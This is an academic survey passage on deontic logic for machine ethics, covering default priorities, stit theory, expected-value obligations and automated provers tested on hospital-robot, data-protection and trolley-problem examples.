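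Horty offers two ways to get obligations from extensions. On the credulous approach, something is obligatory if at least one extension supports it, so conflicting obligations can both hold. On the sceptical approach, it is obligatory only if every extension supports it.

Suppose two patients call a robot at the same time, from beds 1 and 2, and neither call has priority. The credulous approach gives the robot an obligation to visit bed 1 and another to visit bed 2. The sceptical approach obliges it to visit one bed or the other, because both extensions support this disjunction. In defeasible deontic logic, a programmer might express the conflict by making each call forbid a visit to the other bed. The reasoner then derives no obligation to visit either bed, and the robot may stay in the corridor.

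"One or the other" is clearly the best of these answers for choosing an action. The credulous answer is more useful afterwards, because it shows that one patient had a claim that the robot didn't meet. A designer can use the sceptical approach to plan and the credulous one to keep the record. I find it hard to defend the verdict that the robot has no duty to either patient.

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) also covers undercutting, in which something stops a consideration from being a reason at all. If the "officer" is an actor on a film set, the signal gives the driver no reason to proceed, rather than a reason that the red light outweighs. This difference between undercutting and outweighing corresponds to the difference between an exception and an override, and Horty uses it to examine moral particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles.

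### Where priorities come from

None of these logics can establish by itself that an officer's directions take priority over a traffic light. In some of its examples, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* resolves conflicts by adding rules whose conclusions match people's intuitive judgments. This is a reasonable way to encode those judgments, but someone has to make them first.

One common policy is to prefer the more specific norm, and another is to prefer the later one. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) combines them for agents that receive instructions one after another, and proves what happens in each type of conflict:

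- A narrow obligation adds an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition. After "don't enter the bedrooms", the instruction "enter room 4" opens only room 4.
- A narrow prohibition adds an exception to a broader obligation, whichever came first. "Clean every room" and "don't clean room 4" leave the robot to clean the others.
- A broad prohibition completely defeats an earlier, narrower obligation. After "enter room 4", the instruction "don't enter the bedrooms" closes room 4 too.

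The last result makes sense if one person gives both instructions and has changed her mind, but it is riskier in an institution. If a doctor orders hourly checks on the patient in room 4 and a manager later bans robots from all bedrooms at night, the checks stop, though the manager may never have heard of them. Under a traditional legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, so the checks would continue.

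Another option is to give norms numerical weights. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and the agent chooses the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. Under certain conditions on the norms and the agent's beliefs, finding that decision reduces to weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which efficient software exists. Weights resolve every conflict except a tie, but because they are added together, an agent that gives an injury weight 100 and a late delivery weight 1 should injure someone to avoid 101 late deliveries. A superiority relation never has this consequence, but it also can't express that many small duties may together outweigh a larger one.

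Priorities can be the result of reasoning. In Horty's 2007 paper, defaults can determine which other defaults have priority. A hospital could adopt the default that safety rules outrank privacy rules, and a further default could reverse this for particular records. This makes the ranking easier to explain and revise, though it still depends on defaults that somebody chose.

A system can also learn priorities from decided cases, as courts do. When a judge gives a reason for deciding in favor of one side, the decision ranks that reason above the considerations on the other side. Later judges who follow the precedent must not reverse that ranking. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) builds on Horty's theory and cites work by Canavotto and Horty on this kind of feedback. Its example is a therapy assistant based on a language model.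 The assistant begins with two defaults, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's expressed wishes, and the second has priority.

A patient writes to an assistant that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The assistant does nothing, because his location is sensitive data that it must protect. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, so the system adds a default in favour of reporting such risks and ranks it above data protection. The patient then sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting now conflicts with following his wishes, and the system has no ranking of the two from earlier cases. The moral reasoner therefore treats both responses as permissible and leaves the choice to the assistant's ordinary decision-making, which may consider the seriousness of the risk but also how well each response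 serves the assistant's task.

I think it is wrong to leave a possible suicide to that choice by default, even if the next piece of feedback would correct the mistake. A system that learns only from objections has to make each kind of mistake at least once, so designers should settle the most serious conflicts before anyone uses it. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the method with constructed scenarios and plan to study how well it incorporates advice from real overseers.

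It is also unclear how widely a decision in one case should apply to others. If reporting foreseeable harm always outranks privacy, the assistant might report a patient who mentions a dangerous climbing trip. The adviser could give a narrower reason, such as the patient's intention to hurt themselves, but the system would then learn less from each case. If one adviser ranks reporting above the patient's wishes and another does the reverse, the priorities form a cycle. Someone then has to decide which adviser was right, or find a difference between the two cases that justifies both decisions.

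## What an agent ought to do, and what it knows

Suppose a ward's rules settle every conflict of priority, and its reasoner derives Ot, where t means that the patient in bed 4 receives treatment. Two robots and a nurse are on duty. Ot is true if the patient receives treatment in every acceptable world, whoever provides it, so none of the three can tell from the formula whether to go to bed 4. The patient could get no treatment because each leaves it to the others, or a triple dose because all three act.

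### Obligations that belong to someone

Ordinary language uses "ought" both to evaluate a state of affairs (an ought-to-be) and to require somebody to act (an ought-to-do). *Ought and agency* (Skibra, 2022) illustrates the contrast with "There ought not be childhood death and disease" and "You ought to keep that promise".

A logic of what an agent ought to do needs a separate operator for agency, so that a negation can stand between it and the obligation operator O. "It is obligatory that you don't bring about p" then differs from "it is obligatory that you bring about ¬p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if agency is instead built into O, so that Op means "you ought to bring it about that p", the usual definition of Fp as O¬p fails. For example, you must not discipline your neighbour's child, but you have no duty to ensure that the child goes undisciplined, because that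 is for your neighbour to decide.

The Meinong-Chisholm reduction, named after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, uses this operator to define an agent's duties. Under this definition, Jane is obliged to bring it about that p exactly when it is obligatory that Jane brings it about that p. In the ward, O(robot 1 treats the patient) means that robot 1 is obliged to treat the patient.

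The reduction has trouble with duties that somebody else discharges. If a friend returns your library book, you have nothing left to do. But the reduction treats your obligation as requiring that you return the book yourself, so it counts as violated. After a nurse had given a patient a dose, a robot that reasoned this way might treat its own duty to give the dose as unfulfilled and give another. The encyclopedia concludes that either some personal obligations are not obligations to act, or fulfilling an obligation is more complicated than making the obligatory sentence true.

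### Choices in branching time

The reduction also needs an account of what it is to bring something about. Stit theory, whose name abbreviates "sees to it that", supplies one. Nuel Belnap and others developed it from Arthur Prior's logic of branching time, and it has four steps:

1. A moment is a complete state of the world at an instant. Each moment has one past but may have several possible futures, so the moments form a tree.
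2. A history is a complete path through the tree. "The patient will recover" may be true on one history through the present moment and false on another, so the logic evaluates sentences at a moment and a history together.
3. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories through that moment into cells, with each history in exactly one cell. By choosing, the agent confines the future to one cell but doesn't settle which of its histories will happen.
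4. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history in the cell she chooses.

Suppose robot 1 can give the patient a drug now or wait, and four histories are open.

| History | Robot's choice | Patient treated by noon | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Gives the drug | Yes | Yes |
| h2 | Gives the drug | Yes | No |
| h3 | Waits | Yes, by a nurse | Yes |
| h4 | Waits | No | No |

On h1 and h2 the robot sees to it that the patient receives treatment. On h3 the patient also receives treatment, but the robot doesn't see to it, because the same choice could have led to h4. On h1 the robot doesn't see to it that the patient recovers, because the same choice could have led to h2.

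Under step 4, every agent sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. A stricter operator, deliberative stit, also requires that p was not already inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nothing inevitable can then result from anyone's agency, which by definition rules out the widely held view that people can act freely in a deterministic world.

To add obligation, we give each history a number for how good it is. It ought to be that p if p holds in all the best histories still open, much as in Loewer and Belzer's system. This yields every principle of SDL, and also the principle that whatever ought to be is still possible. But if it is already settled that some children will starve tomorrow, they starve in every history still open, even though they ought not to starve.

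### Horty's gambling case

Under the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, Jane ought to see to it that p if she sees to it that p in all the best histories. Horty objects with an example in which you have five dollars and can bet it. If you bet, you end up with ten dollars if you win and nothing if you lose. If you don't bet, you keep the five. Only money matters, and you know nothing about the odds.

| Choice | If the bet would win | If the bet would lose |
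|---|---|---|
| Bet | 10 | 0 |
| Refrain | 5 | 5 |

The best history is the one where you bet and win. In that history you see to it that you bet, so the reduction implies that you ought to bet. But you can't choose to win, because betting only selects the cell that contains both the ten and the zero. The value of the best history in that cell is no reason to prefer the cell to a safe five.

Ranking only histories is a mistake when an agent chooses between actions. Horty's *Agency and obligation* (1996) therefore ranks the actions themselves, using the idea of dominance from decision theory. One action dominates another if its payoff is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some, as *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of his 2001 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains. When an agent has finitely many actions, she ought to see to it that p if every undominated action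 guarantees p.

Betting is better than refraining if the bet would win, and worse if it would lose, so neither action dominates the other. You ought to bet only if every undominated action guarantees that you bet, and refraining doesn't. The same reasoning rules out an obligation to refrain, so you have no obligation either way, as Horty wanted. If the losing bet returned your five dollars, betting would dominate refraining, and you would have an obligation to bet.

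The reduction fails in the same way in the ward. Suppose robot 1 can either treat the patient adequately (value 5) or leave the treatment to a nurse, who would do it better (value 10) but might forget (value 0). Under the reduction, the robot ought to rely on the nurse because the best history is one where she remembers. Under dominance, the robot has no duty to rely on her, but it also has no duty to treat the patient, even if she forgets nine times in ten, because dominance doesn't take into account how likely each circumstance is. This is a serious limitation for a hospital, although Bringsjord and colleagues described Horty's logic as "AI-friendly" when they proposed their hospital robots.

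### The miners

Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft. They have enough sandbags to block one, but that would send all the water into the other and kill anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and the lowest miner drowns. The table gives the number of miners saved.

| Choice | Miners in A | Miners in B |
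|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Most people judge that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. In 2010, Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed an argument against this judgment. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in either A or B, so the rescuers ought to block either A or B.

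The argument holds in stit theory with Horty's ought. The miners' location is a fact about the past, so if they are in A, they are in A on every open history. Blocking A then saves all ten miners on every such history and dominates the other choices. This is an objective ought, which depends on the facts whether or not anyone knows them, while a subjective ought depends on the agent's information. Muñoz and Spencer point out in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that the rescuers subjectively ought to do something they know is objectively wrong, because blocking one of the shafts would certainly be better. They argue that we should reject the idea that an objective ought takes precedence whenever we know what it requires.

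Adding an operator for knowledge to Horty's logic is not enough to represent the rescuers' ignorance. In epistemic logic, an agent knows that p if p is true in every situation she can't distinguish from the actual one. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) shows the problem with a bet taken from Horty and Eric Pacuit. Someone hides a coin under a cup. You may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain, and you get 10 for a correct bet, 0 for a wrong one and 5 for refraining. Whichever side the coin shows, you objectively ought to bet on that side, and so to win. You therefore know that you ought to win, but you don't know which bet would win.

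The logic has to compare the same action in different situations. This is awkward in stit theory because a choice is a set of histories through one particular moment, so betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two unrelated choices. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, link these choices by adding action types, such as "bet on heads". Broersen and Ramírez Abarca think that action types have major technical disadvantages and do not use them. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, use separate operators for objective and subjective oughts, so an agent can have an objective duty without the corresponding subjective one.

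If a subjective ought still relies on dominance, however, it gives the rescuers no guidance. Across the two situations they can't tell apart, blocking A yields 10 and 0, and blocking neither yields 9 and 9, so neither option dominates the other. The rescuers no longer have a duty to block A, but they haven't gained a duty to block neither.

Expected value fills this gap. Let q be the probability that the miners are in A. Blocking A saves 10q miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − q), and blocking neither saves 9. At q = 0.5 the averages are 5, 5 and 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Once q exceeds 0.9, they ought to block A. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds probabilities of this kind to stit theory. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the familiar truth condition, on which you ought to do what you do in all the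 best worlds, but ranking each world by the expected value of the action you perform in it. At q = 0.5, worlds where the rescuers happen to block the right shaft then rank below worlds where they block neither.

This also explains why the argument by cases fails. Its first premise is true for rescuers who know the miners are in A, and its second is true for rescuers who know the miners are in B. The actual rescuers know neither, so they can't combine the two conclusions.

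### Obligations from expected value

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, builds the expected-value ought into a formal proof system, Deontic Action Model Logic. Each possible world has a number for its desirability. An agent at a decision point has at least two actions, and each action keeps only the worlds that could result from it. An action's expected value is the average desirability of the remaining worlds that the agent considers possible. The formula O(α|φ), "the agent ought to do α under condition φ", is true if φ holds after α and no other available action has a higher expected value.

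The miners case has six worlds, one for each combination of the shaft the miners are in and the number who survive. Blocking A leaves two worlds, one where the miners are in A and all ten survive, and one where they are in B and none do, for an average of 5 survivors. Blocking neither shaft leaves the two worlds with nine survivors. The logic therefore makes it obligatory to block neither shaft.

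Unlike the condition in a dyadic obligation, the condition φ is a test on the result of the action and doesn't affect the average. "If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" therefore cannot be written as O(block A|miners in A), which is false while the rescuers don't know where the miners are. One must first represent the rescuers as learning this.

Cignarale's second example concerns a duty to share information. Alice must give a patient one of two drugs. The first almost always works but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time in either case. Alice doesn't know that the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 for her and she ought to give it. If she knew, its value would be 0 and she ought to give the second. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. In the logic, it follows that Bethany ought to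 tell Alice, under the condition that Alice then knows about the allergy and ought to give the second drug.

The result depends on the added condition. Before Alice acts, Bethany considers two outcomes possible, one for each drug, worth 0 and 40. They average to 20 whether she speaks or stays silent, because the model treats Alice's two choices as equally likely in both cases. Speaking and staying silent therefore tie for the highest expected value, and without the added condition the logic permits the conclusion that Bethany ought to do nothing. For telling Alice to have the higher expected value, the model would have to predict that Alice will act on what she hears.

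Cignarale offers proofs that the system is sound (it proves only formulas true in every model) and complete (it proves all of them). The proofs work by translating every formula containing the new O into one without it, but at least one of the translation axioms needs correcting. As printed, it makes O(α|¬φ) equivalent to "α is possible and O(α|φ) is false", without requiring α to have the highest expected value. Since blocking A is not the best action, O(block A|φ) is false for every φ. The axiom then implies that the rescuers ought to block A under a contradictory condition, which the definition of O excludes.

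The system also assumes that all worlds are equally likely, that all agents value them in the same way and that only one agent acts at a time. The first assumption is the most restrictive in practice. To represent an injection that fails once in a hundred attempts, a programmer would need ninety-nine worlds where it succeeds for each one where it fails. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities.

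### Norms that depend on beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* starts from rules instead of values, using the weighted norms described in the previous section. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief". A norm in this logic can apply because of what an agent believes, or merely because of what she can't rule out.

Suppose an autonomous car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but must not do so if there is a cyclist on its right. The designer could forbid the move if the car believes there is a cyclist, or if it considers a cyclist possible. When the car can't tell from its sensors whether a cyclist is there, only the second rule forbids the move.

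Now suppose that the norms refer to the facts: move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching (weight 1), and don't move right if there is a cyclist (weight 2). The car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching but not whether there is a cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have the agent minimise the worst total violation compatible with its beliefs. Moving right could violate the norm of weight 2, while staying put violates only the norm of weight 1, so the car stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, so the subjective and objective optima differ.

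They prove that the two coincide under certain conditions. Every norm's condition must concern the agent's own beliefs, the agent must have settled beliefs about which norms exist and about any relevant matter it doesn't control, and its beliefs must be true. Every available decision must also be consistent with the facts. The car example meets these conditions if we rewrite the norms as "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching and can rule out a cyclist" and "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". Staying put then violates neither norm from either point of view.

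The rewritten norms no longer count the delay as a violation, but the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car. A car that never checked its right side could never rule out a cyclist, and so would never have to make way. The designer therefore needs to add a duty to check. The logic cannot express an obligation to hold a particular belief, but it can express an obligation to check.

Engesser and Ciabattoni also prove that their axioms are sound and complete. Their reduction to MaxSAT covers only norms conditioned on the agent's own beliefs, and they have not yet implemented it. They chose a worst-case rule because the situations compatible with an agent's beliefs may not be equally likely. For the miners, such a rule gives the usual verdict of blocking neither shaft, since that loses at most one miner while blocking one shaft may lose ten. But it gives the same verdict even when the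 rescuers are 99% sure that the miners are in A, although blocking A then has the highest expected value. Designers should use reliable probabilities when they have them. If they have only a list of possibilities, they have little reason to assume, as Cignarale does, that these are equally likely.

### Other agents and failed actions

Stit theory assumes that agents choose independently, so whatever one agent chooses at a moment, every other agent can still make any of her own choices. Horty relies on this when he compares an agent's actions under each combination of choices the other agents could make. The assumption fails if two robots each have the choice "occupy the charger" and only one of them can occupy it. The designer can restore independence by describing the choices as "drive towards the charger", but then neither robot can see to it that it charges.

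A group of agents can have a duty to act even when none of its members does. Suppose moving a patient takes two robots. The outcome has a value of 10 if both lift, 5 if neither does, and 0 if only one does, because the patient falls. For each robot, lifting is better if the other lifts and worse if it doesn't. Neither action dominates, so neither robot has a duty to lift. Considered as a single agent with four joint choices, however, the pair ought to lift, since lifting together is better than every alternative. The robots need a signal or a convention before either can act on this shared duty. Neither of the 2026 systems covers agents who decide simultaneously.

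A choice may also fail to guarantee its intended result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an assassin who aims, fires and kills his victim, although a gust of wind could have deflected the bullet. His choice didn't guarantee a hit, so under stit theory he did not see to it that the bullet hit the victim. The same holds under Belnap's achievement stit, which separates the moment of choice from the later result but also requires a guarantee.

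Under Horty's definition, a robot with an unreliable arm has fewer obligations. If a syringe can slip, no available choice guarantees that the patient gets the drug, so the robot has no obligation to see to it that she does. At most it is obliged to begin the injection, and the designer must add duties to check the result and try again. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent sets its decisions directly and that its beliefs about them are automatically correct. A car that decides to move right therefore counts as moving right even if it is sliding straight ahead on ice. Anyone checking whether autonomous vehicles meet their obligations has to compare the decision with where the car went.

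## Theorem provers and automated deontic reasoners

A robot can use a deontic logic only if a program can find proofs in it. Bringsjord and colleagues tested their 2006 proposal on an example in one such logic, which axiomatizes Horty's account of what an agent ought to see to. Later projects built provers for other deontic logics and tried them on data protection law, a philosophical argument for human rights and the trolley problem.

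### Two robots in intensive care

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues described an example set in a hospital in 2020. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, and doctors expect to wean her off it as she regains strength. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. Robot 1 could end life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. Robot 2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

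The overseers can choose among four ethical codes:

| Code | Robot 1 ought to | Robot 2 ought to | Does the code entail the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | (no rule) | No |
| O | (no rule) | Not delay the drug | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O* | Not end life support | Not delay the drug | Yes |

The example also ranks the outcomes from best to worst: neither robot does harm, a delay alone, a killing alone, and both. The prover tries to derive the best outcome from each code and succeeds only with O*. Codes J and J* require the killing. Code O is compatible with the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it, because it has no rule for robot 1.

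None of this follows from the codes alone, since an obligation doesn't make a robot act. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations: if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it sees to it that p. They regard a stringent obligation as more demanding than an ordinary one, but the two are equivalent in Horty's logic. This is because what an agent ought to do at a moment is the same on every open history, and every available action guarantees whatever holds on all open histories. The paper therefore assumes that the robots do everything they ought to do, even though it set out to explain how we could know that robots will behave ethically.

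The paper compares the assumption to a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the theorem only relates one claim about necessity to another, whereas the assumption is that a robot with a duty to act will do so. Engineers would have to examine the robots to establish that the assumption holds.

The ranking of outcomes is also a premise, and it leaves out the five people waiting for organs. Given these premises, the proof is easy, and Bringsjord and colleagues explain how to reproduce it with an ordinary first-order theorem prover.

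They acknowledge difficulties, including the problem of what someone ought to do after breaking a rule, which they illustrate with a medical version of Chisholm's sentences. In it, a surgeon who skips a lifesaving operation ought not to tell the patient that he will perform it. To keep the reasoning fast, they translate deontic formulas into first-order logic, which already has fast provers.

### A deontic logic inside a general one

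Writing a fast prover for a new logic takes a lot of work, and there are dozens of deontic logics. LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues presented in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, instead uses existing provers for classical higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. A designer defines the truth conditions of a deontic logic in HOL, a technique called shallow semantical embedding, and the provers can then reason in that logic.

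Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, write out the definitions for modal logic. A formula becomes a predicate on worlds, meaning a function that returns true or false for each world. The notation λw. … stands for the function that takes a world w and returns whatever follows the dot, and ∀v means "for every v". If Rwv means that v is an ideal alternative of w, the definitions for SDL are:

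- ¬φ is λw. ¬(φw)
- φ → ψ is λw. (φw → ψw)
- Oφ is λw. ∀v (Rwv → φv)
- "φ is valid" is ∀w (φw)

The symbols on the left belong to the deontic logic, and the symbols on the right belong to HOL. The third definition turns O into a quantifier over ideal worlds. For the office robot, "it ought to mail the letter" at w1 becomes ∀v (Rw1v → mv), which is true because m holds in w2 and w3.

The designer adds one condition, that every world has at least one ideal alternative, and axiom D follows from it. Axiom K and the necessitation rule need no condition. Necessitation, for example, holds because if φ is true at every world, it is true at every ideal alternative of every world, so Oφ is valid.

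System E defines obligation differently, using its ranking of worlds. O(B/A) becomes λw. ∀v ((Av & ∀y (Ay → v is at least as good as y)) → Bv). The embedding takes about thirty lines in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that Benzmüller and colleagues use most.

An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the deontic logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Without this guarantee, the provers might prove formulas that aren't theorems of the deontic logic, or fail to prove some that are. Benzmüller and colleagues proved faithfulness for system E on paper, and they warn that such a proof doesn't rule out bugs in the program.

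Recent work has begun to automate these proofs. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) combines the shallow embedding of propositional modal logic with a deep one, which stores formulas as data and evaluates them with a separate function. Automated provers then showed that the two embeddings agree. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the method to formulas with quantifiers. According to *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026), these are the only two logics handled this way so far, so the dyadic deontic logics still depend on handwritten proofs.

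In a shallow embedding, HOL treats logically equivalent formulas as the same predicate, so the designer can't write rules that depend on how a formula is worded. A deep embedding keeps the wording but is harder to automate.

### Proofs and countermodels

Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends a conjecture to several external provers and, if one succeeds, returns a proof that Isabelle can check. Its Nitpick tool searches for a countermodel, a set of worlds in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A designer needs both tools, because a prover that finds no proof may have run out of time.

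A designer can use the provers to find which obligations follow from a code. Nitpick can show that an obligation doesn't follow, or that a code is consistent, by producing a model of the code. For example, Benzmüller and colleagues asked what follows in system E if the ranking "at least as good as" is transitive. The provers derived a further principle about conditional obligations, but Nitpick found a model in which the principle holds and the ranking isn't transitive, so the two assumptions are not equivalent.

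Nitpick searches only finite models. Benzmüller and colleagues report that it was no help with an embedded version of temporal stit logic, because that logic requires infinite models.

### Unlawfully processed data

Benzmüller and colleagues found a contrary-to-duty problem in European data protection law. Let l mean that a company has processed a customer's data lawfully, and e that it erases the data. In SDL the example is:

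1. Ol. The company ought to process the data lawfully.
2. ¬l → Oe. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase it.
3. O(l → ¬e). It ought to be that the company keeps the data if it has processed it lawfully.
4. ¬l. It has processed the data unlawfully.

The first two norms come from the General Data Protection Regulation, and the third comes from elsewhere, such as the company's agreement with the customer. The four formulas have the same form as the literal translation of Chisholm's sentences. Lines 1 and 3 give O¬e, and lines 2 and 4 give Oe, which contradict each other under axiom D.

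In Isabelle, Nitpick found no model of the formulas, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Benzmüller and colleagues then used the provers to derive that somebody ought to kill Mary, a person who appears in the file but whom none of the norms concern.

The full encoding also records that the data belongs to Peter, a European, and that the regulation protects Europeans' data. It makes these background facts true at every world but the breach true only at the actual one. If the breach were true at every world, it alone would contradict the first norm, because there would be no ideal world in which the company had processed the data lawfully.

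In system E, the norms become O(l/p), O(e/p & ¬l) and O(¬e/p & l), where p means that the regulation protects the data. Nitpick found a model, so the norms are consistent. It also found a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

A company would also want to know whether to erase the data. In SDL, the provers derived both an obligation to erase it and an obligation to keep it. The published tests in system E do not cover this question. In system E, the formulas imply the unconditional obligation O¬e, because in the best worlds the company has processed the data lawfully and keeps it. The duty to erase is only conditional, O(e/p & ¬l), and applies given that the data was processed unlawfully. A compliance program that looked up only unconditional obligations would therefore keep data that the law requires the company to delete, so the program has to check which obligations hold given the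 breach.

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) applies LogiKEy to the Act. It encodes Article 5, on prohibited AI systems, in SDL and uses a dyadic logic for provisions that apply after a breach. It also adds an embedding of a temporal deontic stit logic, which can assign duties to particular agents.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. In outline, the argument runs:

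1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, from my point of view.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every purposive agent, so all of them have this right.

David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument in Isabelle by combining Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations with David Kaplan's logic of demonstratives, which handles words like "I". The formalisation quantifies over agents, purposes and properties. In it, an agent has a right to something if it is ideally obligatory that nobody interfere with the agent's having it. Isabelle verified the derivation, and the provers helped find and fix some minor problems in the argument.

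The most disputed move in Gewirth's argument is from "this is a necessary good for me" to "others must not interfere". In the formal proof, added axioms about goodness give a conditional obligation to pursue one's freedom and well-being if they are a necessary good. The proof then detaches an unconditional obligation. This step requires that the agent could either have or lack freedom and well-being, so another axiom states that they are contingent. A further axiom leads from the obligation to a ban on interference. The proof is valid, but someone who rejects the argument can reject one of these axioms, and the formalisation shows exactly which ones it needs.

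The choice of logic matters too. Kjos-Hanssen showed that under Carmo and Jones's conditions, duties about one matter can imply duties about an unrelated one. The result would be more convincing if the proof also worked in a logic without this defect.

### Automating double effect

The doctrine of double effect permits some acts that have both good and harmful effects. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give five conditions for such an act:

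1. The act is not forbidden.
2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would prefer a situation in which the act was unnecessary.

They formalised the first four. The fifth requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which they left for future work.

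The deontic cognitive event calculus is a logic that includes the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events change what is true over time. It adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation, each with an agent and a time attached. Inference rules, rather than possible worlds, give the operators their meaning, so a designer can't get a countermodel like those Nitpick provides.

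A first-order prover can't treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. The prover would substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" in what the detective knows, and derive a contradiction.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's ShadowProver avoids this by "shadowing". It replaces each formula about knowledge, belief and so on with a single letter, which leaves nothing inside for the first-order prover to substitute. If that prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for the special operators, adds the results to the premises and tries again. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes the algorithm but leaves proofs of its soundness and completeness to future work, so users have to trust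 ShadowProver more than they would Isabelle.

The tests use two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first problem, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of it, which will stop the trolley and kill that person. Each death has a value of −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5.

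Switching the trolley and pushing the third person both satisfy the first three conditions. To check the fourth, the program deletes every formula that mentions the third person and tests whether the other two would still survive. They would survive in the switching case because the trolley would still change tracks. In the pushing case they would die without someone to push, so the third person's death is a means to saving them. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing, which matches most people's judgments.

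| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of the fourth condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

The first and third conditions took another 0.57 seconds for both problems together, so the whole test took about four seconds. That is fast enough for planning, but too slow for a vehicle that has to brake. The test was also small compared with the four million formulas that Bringsjord and colleagues had in mind in 2006.

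The test for means depends on how the programmer writes the facts. If a single formula recorded both the third person's position and the layout of the tracks, deleting it would also remove the side track, and switching might then fail the test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect".

The test of intention has a different weakness. The programmers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and a rule of the logic turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention. The prover therefore finds the intention the programmers put there. In a learned system, somebody would first have to discover the intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method cannot verify a black box.

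The first condition and part of the third require only that the prover fail to find a proof that the act is forbidden or that the agent intends the harm. The 2006 proposal was stricter because it required a proof that the act was permissible. The difference matters because the calculus is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question in it. If the search for a proof of harmful intent runs out of time, a careless designer might count the condition as met.

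Govindarajulu and colleagues also describe a version that allows self-sacrifice, in which an agent may use harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself. This condition requires the agent to have beliefs about itself as itself, because a robot might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7.

### Choosing a reasoner

Designers can also use defeasible logic rule engines or answer set programming. These are less expressive than HOL but more predictable. The table gives the complexity of the main reasoning task for each type of system.

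| System | What it can express | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic rules without variables | Exceptions, priorities, compensation for breaches | Linear time |
| Answer set programs without variables | Defaults, constraints, alternative worlds | NP-complete, or Σ₂ᵖ-complete if rules can conclude "A or B" |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic before they add beliefs | Conditional norms about single facts or other norms | NP-complete for consistency, co-NP-complete for validity |
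| SDL | Obligations about any formula, including other obligations | PSPACE-complete |
| System E | Conditional and contrary-to-duty obligations | Decidable |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Time, quantifiers, beliefs and intentions | Undecidable |
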